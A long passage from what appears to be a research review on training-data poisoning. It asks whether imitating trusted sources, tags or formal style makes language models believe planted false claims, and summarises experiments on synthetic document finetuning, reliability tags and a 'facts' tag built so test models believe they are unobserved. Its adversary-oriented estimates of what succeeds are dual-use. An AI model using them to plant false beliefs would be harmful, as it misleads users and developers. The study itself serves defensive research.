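A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because it may find information that the model never uses. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises this problem for models that read a document contradicting what they learned in training. It swaps activations between prompts with high-authority and low-authority sources to test whether those activations contribute to the model's choice. The same kind of swap could test whether the model uses the tag information when the alias comes first.

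Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a version of selective retrieval that needs no record of the tag. The model might always retrieve from wherever it stores reliable definitions, and get noise for any alias that isn't there. They find this plausible. But a probe should then be able to tell a retrieved definition from noise, and it could not with the standard word order.

### A tag that comes to mean "this is true"

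A simpler reading is that the first stage teaches the model what the tags mean. If the reliable tag comes to mean "is" and the unreliable one "is not", the second stage amounts to training on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie". That would explain why the model links bgn with Darwin more strongly than qwe with Curie.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this an insightful interpretation but not a principled explanation. Neither stage rewarded the model for applying the meanings to new aliases, and they doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from this account alone. That objection may be a bit strict, since models often generalise in ways that training doesn't directly reward. But the account doesn't explain why a model that interprets a tag correctly would learn less from the text that follows it.

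They also skipped the first stage and trained only on the second-stage definitions, replacing the random strings with "is" and "is not", whose meanings the model already knew. The model learned the "is" statements better when the test asked for the name behind an alias, but not when it asked about attributes such as the person's country. The known words therefore reproduced only part of the effect of the random tags, which had affected both kinds of question. However, skipping the first stage also gave the model no practice in using definitions to answer questions about attributes.

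A meaningless string can acquire a function, as the hashed domain names did in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. One of that paper's preliminary hypotheses is that models learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. Jia and Wu (2026) provide a more direct demonstration in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which an annotation, such as "(Reward: 5)", always marked the correct option. When they moved the annotation to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Models trained without annotations chose the marked option only 12% to 16% of the time.

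Models followed an annotation more often if it had been accurate in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misleading annotation 5.3% of the time if the annotation had been right for half of the training questions, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. The exact wording mattered less, as a model trained on "Reward" also followed a label reading "Quality: High" on 80% of questions where the label marked a wrong option.

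In these tests, however, the annotation appears next to the question. The results show that a reliable cue can control a model's answer, but not that it changes how much the model learns from a document it will never see again. The same limit applies to Sutradhar and Roger's "facts" tag, although its influence extended to false claims from public datasets and to facts rewritten as news articles.

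### Authors who tend to be truthful

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people and organisations whose writing is usually accurate may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group them into what the paper calls a truthful persona. It would infer from a passage which group the writer belongs to, then continue the passage as that group would.

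Their first piece of evidence comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the model's activations on the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model picks up a persona while processing the question, but they acknowledge that the signal may only reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it.

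They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% |

General question-answering data didn't produce the same improvement, so practice with the format can't explain it. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%.

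The model may not need to identify authors to generalise this way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that many surprising effects of fine-tuning amount to adding the same vector to the model's activations for every input. They studied the same fine-tuning method that Joshi and colleagues used. If the same thing happened in Alpaca, fine-tuning pushed every answer towards truthfulness or away from it. That would support a general distinction between truthful and untruthful answers, but it would provide little evidence on whether source cues can trigger it.

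Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is more informative about sources because they controlled who wrote what. They trained a small transformer from scratch on equations, each labelled with the author who produced it. Every operator had a true and a false interpretation. For example, an operator's true interpretation might be addition and its false one subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true interpretation and 1 under the false one. Truthful authors used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

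In the training data, some authors used only three of the four operators. When the other authors formed clear truthful and untruthful groups, the model's answers for the missing operator followed each author's record on the other three, so an author who had been truthful on those got mostly true answers. When each of the other authors was right about a different pair of operators, there were no such groups, and the model's answers stopped following the record. It gave false answers even for the three-operator author with the best record, whose closest match in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

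The model also seemed to compute both answers before giving one. Just before it answered, probes could recover the true result 92% to 100% of the time and the false result 79% to 96%, depending on the author. For results of unrelated operations, the figures were about 46% and 25%. If large models do the same, a planted page about the Karsten Bridge would not necessarily replace the date 1913. The weights could hold both dates, and the persona would determine which one the model gives.

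### Does training reward a model for tracking truth?

The persona hypothesis needs true statements to occur together, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned that condition into a precise model. Each of their artificial texts makes two statements, and both are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, both get random answers. Someone who can tell from the first statement which kind of text it is will predict the second one better. With very many possible answers, the average saving is

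H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true texts, the saving was enough for a one-layer model to learn to tell true texts from false ones. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and after about 7,500 its activations abruptly began to separate the two kinds of text. It then became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement. The texts had no stylistic cues, so the model could judge a text only by comparing its first statement with facts it had already learned.

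This rewards a model for tracking reliability, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage does not. However, the reward applies within a single document and doesn't directly favor learning less from unreliable documents. It may do so indirectly, though this is only an inference, because a model that already predicts errors on a certain kind of page can predict a false date there without changing much of its output elsewhere.

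The evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label normally marks events that didn't happen according to the article, so an accurate report of two cancelled meetings would count. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether lies cluster. They also ran a more relevant test, in which Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, though those sentences were in its prompt.

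It seems doubtful that a model has a single truthful persona for every subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that distinguish true from false, some across many domains and others in only one. Pushing the activations along a domain-specific pattern made the model favour correct answers more, while pushing them along the general one made it favour them slightly less. A model might therefore give little weight in medicine to an author's good record on history.

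### What would an imitator have to copy?

None of these experiments tested an imitator, so the table is inference from the explanations.

| If this is right | An imitator would have to copy | Must the cue be present when someone asks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | the cues that shape how the model processes the claim, placed before it | No, only in training |
| Selective retrieval | the cues that determine how the model stores the claim | No, but the question must be of a kind that makes the model use that store |
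| Learned meaning | any cue with the right meaning, even in different words | No, only in training |
| Truthful persona | the shared habits of truthful authors, perhaps including accuracy on other facts | Yes, unless the model adopts the truthful persona by default |

The exception for the truthful persona could matter a great deal because fine-tuning may make that persona the default. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for truthfulness changes which stored answer a model picks. The model might then favor claims it associates with the truthful persona, regardless of what the user writes. The persona account also implies that tone alone would be a poor disguise for a poisoned page if the model compares the page's other statements with what it has learned.

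An experiment with more natural cues suggests that a model can favour a source even when the question doesn't resemble it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people, with one version in newspaper style and the other in the style of a novel. When tested with short, plain statements, the model favoured the newspaper version 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time when the test statements were in the style of a novel, although it should have favoured the novel's version if the question had to match the source. This is evidence against a persona that the question must call up, but not against one that the model adopts by default.

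Li and colleagues also studied where such preferences could come from. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and varied how many unattributed biographies agreed with each group. The model came to favour the group with more support, even for people with only one biography on each side. The model's activations separated the two groups when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography but not when it came at the end, which fits the word-order results for random tags.

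The preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. Fine-tuning erased it when the data supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed it when the data agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. An imitator may therefore gain more from a style when other texts in that style agree better with the rest of the training data.

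## Does a trusted label or a credible style make a false claim more believed?

Mimicking a trusted source works only if the source's label or style makes a model more likely to believe a false claim, even when the claim conflicts with other things the model has learned. The few direct tests of this have had mixed results. A random tag with a record of accuracy can lead a model to favor a false statement over a true one from a distrusted source, but the name of a real institution seems to make no difference.

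### False definitions with a reliable tag

In the main two-stage experiment, the reliable tag never appeared on a definition that contradicted the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version in which it sometimes did. To the first stage they added some aliases with the reliable tag and a false definition, and others with the unreliable tag and a true one. They then varied how well the tags matched the facts:

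α = share of reliable-tag definitions that are true = share of unreliable-tag definitions that are false

For example, if each tag covered 1,000 aliases, α = 0.95 would mean 950 true and 50 false definitions with the reliable tag, and the reverse with the unreliable one. At α = 0.5, each tag would have 500 true and 500 false definitions, so it would carry no information about which were true. The model also trained on questions and answers about these aliases, so it had evidence against every false definition.

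The test question asked for the name behind an alias, and the experimenters measured how often the model gave the name in the definition, whether or not it was true. At α = 0.5, the tags had no effect on how often it did so. The model gave the definition's name more often when the definition agreed with the answers, so the answers clearly influenced the model even though they were in separate documents. At α = 0.95, the tag mattered more than agreement, and the model was more likely to repeat a false definition with the reliable tag than a true one with the unreliable tag.

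This is the clearest laboratory case of a trusted cue making a false statement more believed. The second stage of the main experiment contained no evidence against the new definitions, so it could not show whether a trusted cue outweighs such evidence. Here, the result at α = 0.5 shows that the model could use the evidence, but the tag outweighed it once the tag had been right often enough. Someone who imitates a source that is right 19 times out of 20 and adds a false statement hopes for the same outcome.

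A careful reader would do better than the model by ignoring the tag and comparing each definition with the answers, which agree with every true definition and contradict every false one. The model had in effect learned a shortcut that works 95% of the time, and an adversary would target the cases where it fails.

However, the test favours the definition. The answers give an alias's occupation or region but never a name, and in the main experiment the model never named the person the answers described, so the false name had no other name to compete with. For the Karsten Bridge, 1913 and 1931 are rival answers to the same question, so a trusted page might gain less. The sweep also can't separate a bonus for the trusted tag from a penalty on the distrusted one.

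### A tag that the trainer wants the model to believe

Sutradhar and Roger built a cue that makes a model accept false claims, for use in safety testing. Such tests can benefit from a model holding a false belief, for instance that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document finetuning can produce these beliefs, but each new set needs its own training run. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever a tester wrote in a "facts" tag in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that comes before the user's questions.

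In the main training examples, the tag always agreed with the document after it, much like the reliable tag at α = 1. Some examples used true facts so that the tag would not signal falsehood. The table shows how often models then used new false facts without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

| Facts in training | Belief in new false facts |
|---|---|
| none (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

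Beyond the first hundred facts, each tenfold increase in their number raised the rate by roughly ten percentage points. Extra documents about the same facts had much less effect. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 28% to 32%. This suggests that the model learned a general rule about the tag from seeing it hold across many subjects. The effect was weaker on less familiar material. For false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 16% after 100 training facts and 60% after 4,000.

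One of their measurements compares false statements inside and outside the tag. It uses a Jacobian lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour, and counts words such as "false" and "wrong". When a false statement was in the system prompt without the tag, these words appeared less in the trained models than in the original. When the same statement was in the tag, they hardly appeared at all. Training had apparently made the models less sceptical of the prompt in general, and the tag reduced their scepticism further.

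The tag worked more like an instruction in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 false facts, the model acted on about 90% of new ones, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

The study shows that a cue can lead a model to assert false claims it would otherwise reject, but under conditions an adversary would not have. The claim is in the prompt when the model answers, and the trainer wants the effect and controls the tag's record. Someone who publishes a web page controls neither the prompt nor the tag's record. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool, not one for deployed models.

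### Real institutions, invented ones and none

*Believe It or Not* has the closest test of what an imitator could do with ordinary text. It cites the work on random tags and tests whether the same kind of trust affects synthetic document finetuning.

The researchers started from detailed accounts of worlds in which a false claim is true. In one, cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents that reinforced the account, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually with one false claim per model.

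To test credibility, they had Anthropic's model Claude revise the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible.

| Revision | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | no difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions | no difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | no difference |
| Lay language in place of technical language | somewhat lower on some tests |

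Amplification, as defined here, was about 1 for a famous name, so an adversary who attributed the cake claim to a real culinary institute would have gained nothing over one who cited no source.

The result for lay language is harder to interpret. Belief fell most on a test that shows the model long, highly technical accounts, and a model trained on lay text may do worse there simply because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Rewriting the documents in lay language also tended to make them more generic. The researchers can't determine exactly what lowered the scores and say only that technical markers of authority may have a marginal effect.

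Other properties of the documents mattered much more. In a separate comparison, the researchers began with poor documents that contradicted the underlying account in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". Revising them to agree with the account, or to state its content more directly, increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic increased it much less. This suggests that models can't be relied on to discount planted text because it looks careless.

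The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference on direct questions about the false claim. On indirect questions, such as a request to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, models trained on varied documents applied the claim far more often. Documents also worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length, but this advantage could come from their variety just as easily as from a credible format.

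Belief also depended on the number of documents. Among training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on simple tests, while belief in the least plausible claims kept rising with more documents. For plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on 40,000 documents, if the total amount of training stayed the same. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the set to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

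The claims ranged from events after the model's training data ended to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To measure each claim's prior plausibility, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions before training it on the claims and recorded the probability it gave to the false option. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in belief between claims (an r² near 0.6). The model's own plausibility rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted less. Belief in very implausible claims could also vary with the task. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

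These findings suggest that an adversary should put more effort into stating a plausible falsehood plainly and consistently in thousands of varied documents than into mimicking trusted sources. Such a falsehood would succeed with or without a famous name attached.

### Newspapers against novels

A year earlier, Li and colleagues did find an effect of style in their experiment with conflicting biographies. They used 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Every person had two conflicting sets of details, and the model read each set in five biographies, all in one style. After five passes through the data, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to matching short statements:

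preference for style A = share of test pairs in which the statement from A gets the higher probability

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

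On average, the model preferred both formal styles to both informal ones and had almost no preference within either pair, but the results varied widely between details. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 80.1% of the time for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. When the test statements were in the style of a novel, the pattern changed, and the preference was largest for the subject studied, at 83.5%. So the size of the advantage for a date, such as the Karsten Bridge's, could depend on how someone words the question.

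The measure counts wins regardless of margin. If the model gave one birthplace a probability of 0.021 and the other 0.020, the first would score a full win. The table therefore shows that formal style shifts probabilities in a consistent direction, but not by how much, so the 63.9% can't be converted into an amplification.

The apparent effect of formality may also be due to directness. A newspaper-style biography in the data begins with the person's date and place of birth, while one in the style of a novel begins with "Once upon a time" and has the city of Paris give birth to somebody "destined to make a mark". When the researchers trained the model on one style at a time, without conflicting information, it learned faster from the newspaper and scientific styles and ended up more accurate. This could reflect trust, or the details could just be easier to extract from plainer sentences.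 *Believe It or Not* found that direct statement matters a great deal, which makes the second explanation quite plausible.

Easier sentences can't fully explain the preference, though, because it vanished when other biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, which wouldn't have changed how easy the sentences were. The experiments with made-up newspaper names avoid this problem, since each biography began with "According to" and a name, and the rest came from the same set of neutral templates.

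In another version, every biography named the same newspaper, "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other. The model again came to prefer the group that agreed with more of the other biographies. A source cue therefore doesn't have to be a fixed name or phrase. A model could in principle learn, for example, that an outlet was reliable only until a certain year.

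Preferences for formal style also appeared in Pythia and two Chinese models, and were stronger in larger Pythia models. In the comparison between newspapers and social media, the four models with about 7 billion parameters scored between 57.2% and 77.3%.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now old and small, and Li and colleagues warn that they may not apply to real data. No one appears to have published a follow-up testing whether current models show the same preferences during training. Later work, such as Schuster and colleagues' study, puts the conflicting documents in the prompt rather than the training data.

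### Why do the results disagree?

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. The effect of random tags and the preference for newspaper style both grew with size, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama in *Believe It or Not* should have shown more source trust than the smaller models, but it showed none for names.

A better candidate explanation is that real names are weak evidence of whether a text is true, since hoaxes and novels also mention famous universities. In the sweep, a statement with the reliable tag was true 95% of the time and one with the unreliable tag 5% of the time. The odds of truth were therefore 19 to 1 for one tag and 1 to 19 for the other, a ratio of 361. In an invented example, if web pages mentioning a famous university were right 90% of the time and pages mentioning no institution were right 85% of the time, the odds would be 9 to 1 and about 5.7 to 1, a ratio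 of only 1.6. If a model learns source weights from such differences, it would probably give the university little weight.

The revisions in *Believe It or Not* were also a mild form of mimicry. They changed which people and institutions the documents mentioned, but not who appeared to have published them. Quoting a professor is a weaker cue than putting a university's domain name at the top of the page. All the documents also began with the same artificial marker, which the researchers used to keep the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. That marker may have given every version of a document the same apparent source, though nobody has tested this.

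The marker that Allen-Zhu and Li put on useful biographies was likewise far more informative than a famous name, but it indicated repetition rather than truth.

Another candidate is saturation. If 40,000 documents are enough to convince a model whatever their source, a better source has nothing to add. A simple formula illustrates this:

belief = 1 − e^(−w × n / 5,000)

Here n is the number of documents and w is the source weight. Suppose w is 1 without a trusted cue and 1.5 with one. The figures below are hypothetical.

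| Documents | Belief without the cue | Belief with the cue | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 63.2% | 77.7% | 1.23 |
| 40,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

The source weight is the same in every row, but an experiment with 40,000 documents would not detect it. In *Believe It or Not*, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so the credibility test was probably well past the steepest part of the curve for plausible claims. Planted documents also made up half of the training examples in that test. An adversary with a few hundred pages in a developer's whole collection would be at the low end of the curve.

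Saturation doesn't explain everything either. The harder tests and the least plausible claims still had room for improvement at 10,000 documents. On one of the harder tests, lay language lowered the scores of models trained on the same set of documents, so the scores could change, but changing the names had no effect. Saturation could still be the explanation if lay language lowered those scores only because the test was technical. That possibility is one reason the existing data can't settle the matter.

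The last candidate explanation is the absence of rival documents. In the sweep, the questions contradicted every false definition, and in Li and colleagues' biographies, half of the text contradicted the other half. In *Believe It or Not*, the planted documents were meant to support a single account, and the web pages mixed in with them served other purposes. The opposition came mainly from what the model had learned before. An example shows why this could matter. If a model gives 100 newspaper pages a weight of 1.5 each and 100 forum pages a weight of 1 each, the newspaper version of a claim has 150 out of 250 units of support, or 60%. Without the forum pages, it has 100%, however much weight each newspaper page gets.

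But source weights can matter even without competing claims. In the second stage of the main tag experiment, nothing competed with the new definitions, and the model still learned more from those with the reliable tag. The faster learning from formal biographies also appeared without conflicting claims, although plainer sentences might explain that. Competing claims probably make a small preference easier to detect, particularly with a measure that counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trains models on right and wrong answers to the same question, but it gives both the same format, so it can't show what a source cue would add.

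The best explanation for the result on names seems to be that the cues were weak, since weak cues would leave belief unchanged even on tests where it could have changed. Whether stronger cues, such as a respected domain name at the top of a page, make a false claim more believed is an open question. The result at 40,000 documents provides very little evidence about whether such a cue would help an adversary who can plant only ten.

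### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary the cue, the number of documents and the presence of rivals together. The claims should concern subjects about which the model knows nothing, such as invented bridges, so that differences in prior plausibility stay small. Each false claim would appear in one of 24 conditions:

- **Cue:** none, a mention of a famous institution, a respected publisher's name at the top, or a random tag with a record of being right 95% of the time.
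- **Number of documents:** 10, 300 or 10,000.
- **Rivals:** none, or an equal number of documents with the correct answer and no source cue.

With 20 claims in each condition, this requires about 1.6 million planted documents and 0.8 million rival ones. *Believe It or Not* gives the cost of generating 40,000 documents as $16 to $80, depending on the model that writes them. At those prices, generating all the documents would cost about $1,000 to $5,000, not counting training.

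The random tag tests whether the experiment can detect source weights. If it has no effect at 10 or 300 documents, the experiment is probably too insensitive to detect them, and a null result for real publishers would mean little. The researchers should use the same document wording for every cue and rotate the claims between conditions in repeated runs. Otherwise, the effect of direct wording or a plausible date could be mistaken for the effect of trust.

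An experiment that attached a publisher's name only to false claims, and contradicted half of them, could destroy the trust it was meant to measure, just as balanced data erased the preference for newspapers. The training data would therefore need many more true claims with each cue, enough to preserve the cue's record of reliability. For the real publishers and institutions, genuine pages could easily supply these claims.

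| If names had no effect because of | The experiment should find that |
|---|---|
| weak real-world cues | the random tag raises belief, but mentions of institutions do little at any number of documents |
| saturation | institutions and publishers raise belief at 10 or 300 documents but not at 10,000 |
| a lack of rivals | institutions and publishers raise belief only where correct documents compete |

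More than one of these could be true. A publisher's name might matter while a mention of an institution doesn't, and the name might matter only when there are few documents. The researchers should also record the probability the model assigns to the false answer. With ten documents, the model may rarely output 1931 whichever cue they carry, so a count of wrong answers could miss a real difference between the cues.

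## Does agreement among documents protect the truth?

A language model learns about the Karsten Bridge only from text and can't check the bridge itself, so a source can build a record of reliability during training only by agreeing with other text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the reliable tag was the one whose definitions agreed with the answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the models favoured the newspapers that more of the unattributed biographies supported. An adversary can manufacture this signal of reliability by publishing many documents that agree with each other.

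Matching documents support the planted claim directly, even if their source has no track record of accuracy, and most of the evidence concerns this effect. They might also improve the track record of a source the adversary controls, giving its later claims more influence, but this probably requires many documents about many different facts. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, training on more facts increased a model's acceptance of new false claims much more than training on extra documents about the same facts, though a single document for each of 40 facts had no visible effect.

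### Copying the proportions in the text

Suppose ten pages give the bridge's opening year, seven saying 1913 and three saying 1931. If a model gives 1931 a probability of q and 1913 the rest, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln(1 − q) − 0.3 ln q

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is about 0.61, compared with about 0.76 at q = 0.1. Training therefore pushes a model with no other information about the bridge to match the proportions in the text, whichever year is true.

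Even a model that only copies the proportions in its training data gives the truth some protection, because independent mistakes tend to differ. Suppose 40 pages correctly date a bridge to 1913 and 60 pages give a wrong year. If those 60 pages all give different years, 1913 has 40% of the support and no other year has more than 1%. If they all say 1931, the false year has 60%. Accurate authors agree because they describe the same bridge, but careless authors usually have no reason to make the same mistake unless a popular misconception or an adversary gives them one.

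A harder question is whether training protects the truth beyond this, by giving a correct answer more probability than its share of the text.

### Errors with and without a pattern

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they were coherent, meaning that one false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. For example, the correct answer to "simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, while the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5.

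Krestnikov's main measure is the aggregate share:

aggregate share = P(correct answer) ÷ [P(correct answer) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data scores exactly 50%, since half of the solutions to each problem are correct. The score's denominator sums the probabilities of all the answers because comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time can mislead. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and, without having memorized which error was in the data, spreads the other 0.5 evenly over twelve possible wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 0.042, so the correct one is far more probable than any of them. But the model still scores 50% and does not favor correct answers overall, since the wrong answers together are just as probable.

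| Model size (parameters) | Correct answer's share against random errors | Correct answer's share against a coherent error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models gave correct answers more often than their share of the training data, and only when the errors were random. Small models also put probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't show that they favoured mistakes. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on a related set of problems with no false rule scored only 64.1%. On a second corpus, the advantage over random errors appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

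The coherent scores are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. So when true and false solutions were equally common, a consistent falsehood did about as well as the truth. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan". The models favoured the true paragraph 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

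The model's preference then depended on how common the false rule was. When 60% of the solutions followed the coherent false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, the figure rose to 90%. Random errors were much less effective, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share would be 20% if the model copied proportions, but it was 36.1% at 86 million parameters. An adversary who wants a model to repeat the false date 1931 would gain little from spreading other wrong dates as well.

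### Errors a model can predict

An error can look varied and still follow a pattern. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov made each answer wrong by one of ten offsets, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. For instance, a 7 might mean the answer to a multiplication was always three too high. The table shows the results for five model sizes, again with 50% as the baseline.

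| How the training data chose its wrong answers | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a digit the model could learn to use | 43.1–44.7% |

When the model could learn which error to expect, the correct answer went from about 5 points above the baseline to about 7 points below it. If the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%.

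This doesn't mean the models came to prefer the false answers. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had a 65.1% share when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The share could also have fallen because the models became less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish between these explanations. The random and learnable versions also contained different problems.

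One coherent error did lose to the truth, in another set of problems where the false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result. The remaining correct steps may fit badly with a single wrong one, in which case a lie inside an otherwise accurate article might be at a disadvantage, but nobody has tested this.

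Krestnikov has also withdrawn three claims from the paper's first version: that models reject more complex false systems more strongly, that coherent errors do worse than chance against the truth, and that the preference for truth exists at every model size. The main evidence for the complexity claim was that models preferred the correct answer 79% of the time when the errors followed two false rules, up from 47% with one. The aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the increase came from dividing probability between more wrong answers. Despite the paper's title, compression is now only the idea that motivated the experiments.

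The truth keeps only a modest advantage over unpredictable errors, seen in small models and mostly in formal mathematics. This gives little reason to expect protection against poisoning, because planted claims normally agree with one another. *Believe It or Not* also found that consistency among documents mattered far more than the credibility of their sources.

### When the model already knows the answer

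Krestnikov's models learned truth and error together from scratch. A developer who updates a finished model starts with one that has already been trained on the truth many times. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this case with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest land animal. They then trained the models for about 12,000 steps only on statements about these facts, some true and some false.

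| Share of training texts with the false version | Later answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all shares of false texts from 50% upwards, but the detailed results show a much smaller effect at 50%. Between a quarter and a third of answers typically matched neither version, so with half the texts false, roughly 40% of answers were still correct and about 30% were false. Earlier knowledge therefore seems to have given the truth some advantage when true and false texts were equal in number, but that advantage was gone once 90% or more of the texts were false.

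Models often kept an answer through a long stretch of training and then switched suddenly. When the texts were all false, the answers visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. Early in training, models could also give reasons for the new answers. One wrote that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Later the explanations broke down into repetition while the false answers remained, so such heavy training evidently damaged more than the targeted facts.

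Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts moved further than specialised ones. If frequent repetition in pretraining made a fact harder to dislodge, we would expect the opposite. A sample of 52 facts is too small to conclude that famous facts are easy targets, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming they are safe.

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals shows more precisely how a model responds to the number of statements supporting each claim. They kept the true statements in the training data for two small Qwen2.5 models at 465 per capital and added false ones for eleven countries. They then measured the false capital's share of the total probability the model gave to the false and true capitals, averaging over tokens where a name had several.

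| Model (parameters) | False statements added per capital | False share of all statements about it | Average preference for the false capital | False capital wins on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 100 | 18% | 17% | not reported |
| 0.5 billion | 1,000 | 68% | 61% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | 500 | 52% | 43% | 54.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 68% | 57% | 100% |

The models' preference for the false capital is close to the false share of the text or somewhat below it, as if they were copying proportions with a small allowance for what they had already learned. The results for direct questions are more extreme because only one capital can be the answer. Raising the false share from 52% to 68% of the statements almost doubled the adversary's success. On this evidence, an adversary needs only a moderate majority of false statements.

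Smaller numbers of false documents had little effect that a user would notice. When the researchers spread 999 false statements over all the targets, neither model named a false capital in 55 answers. But the smaller model assigned the first token of the false capital a probability of 12.79%, compared with 0.66% after truthful training. In a separate test, eight alternative documents per country had no effect on the models' choices after much stronger truthful training.

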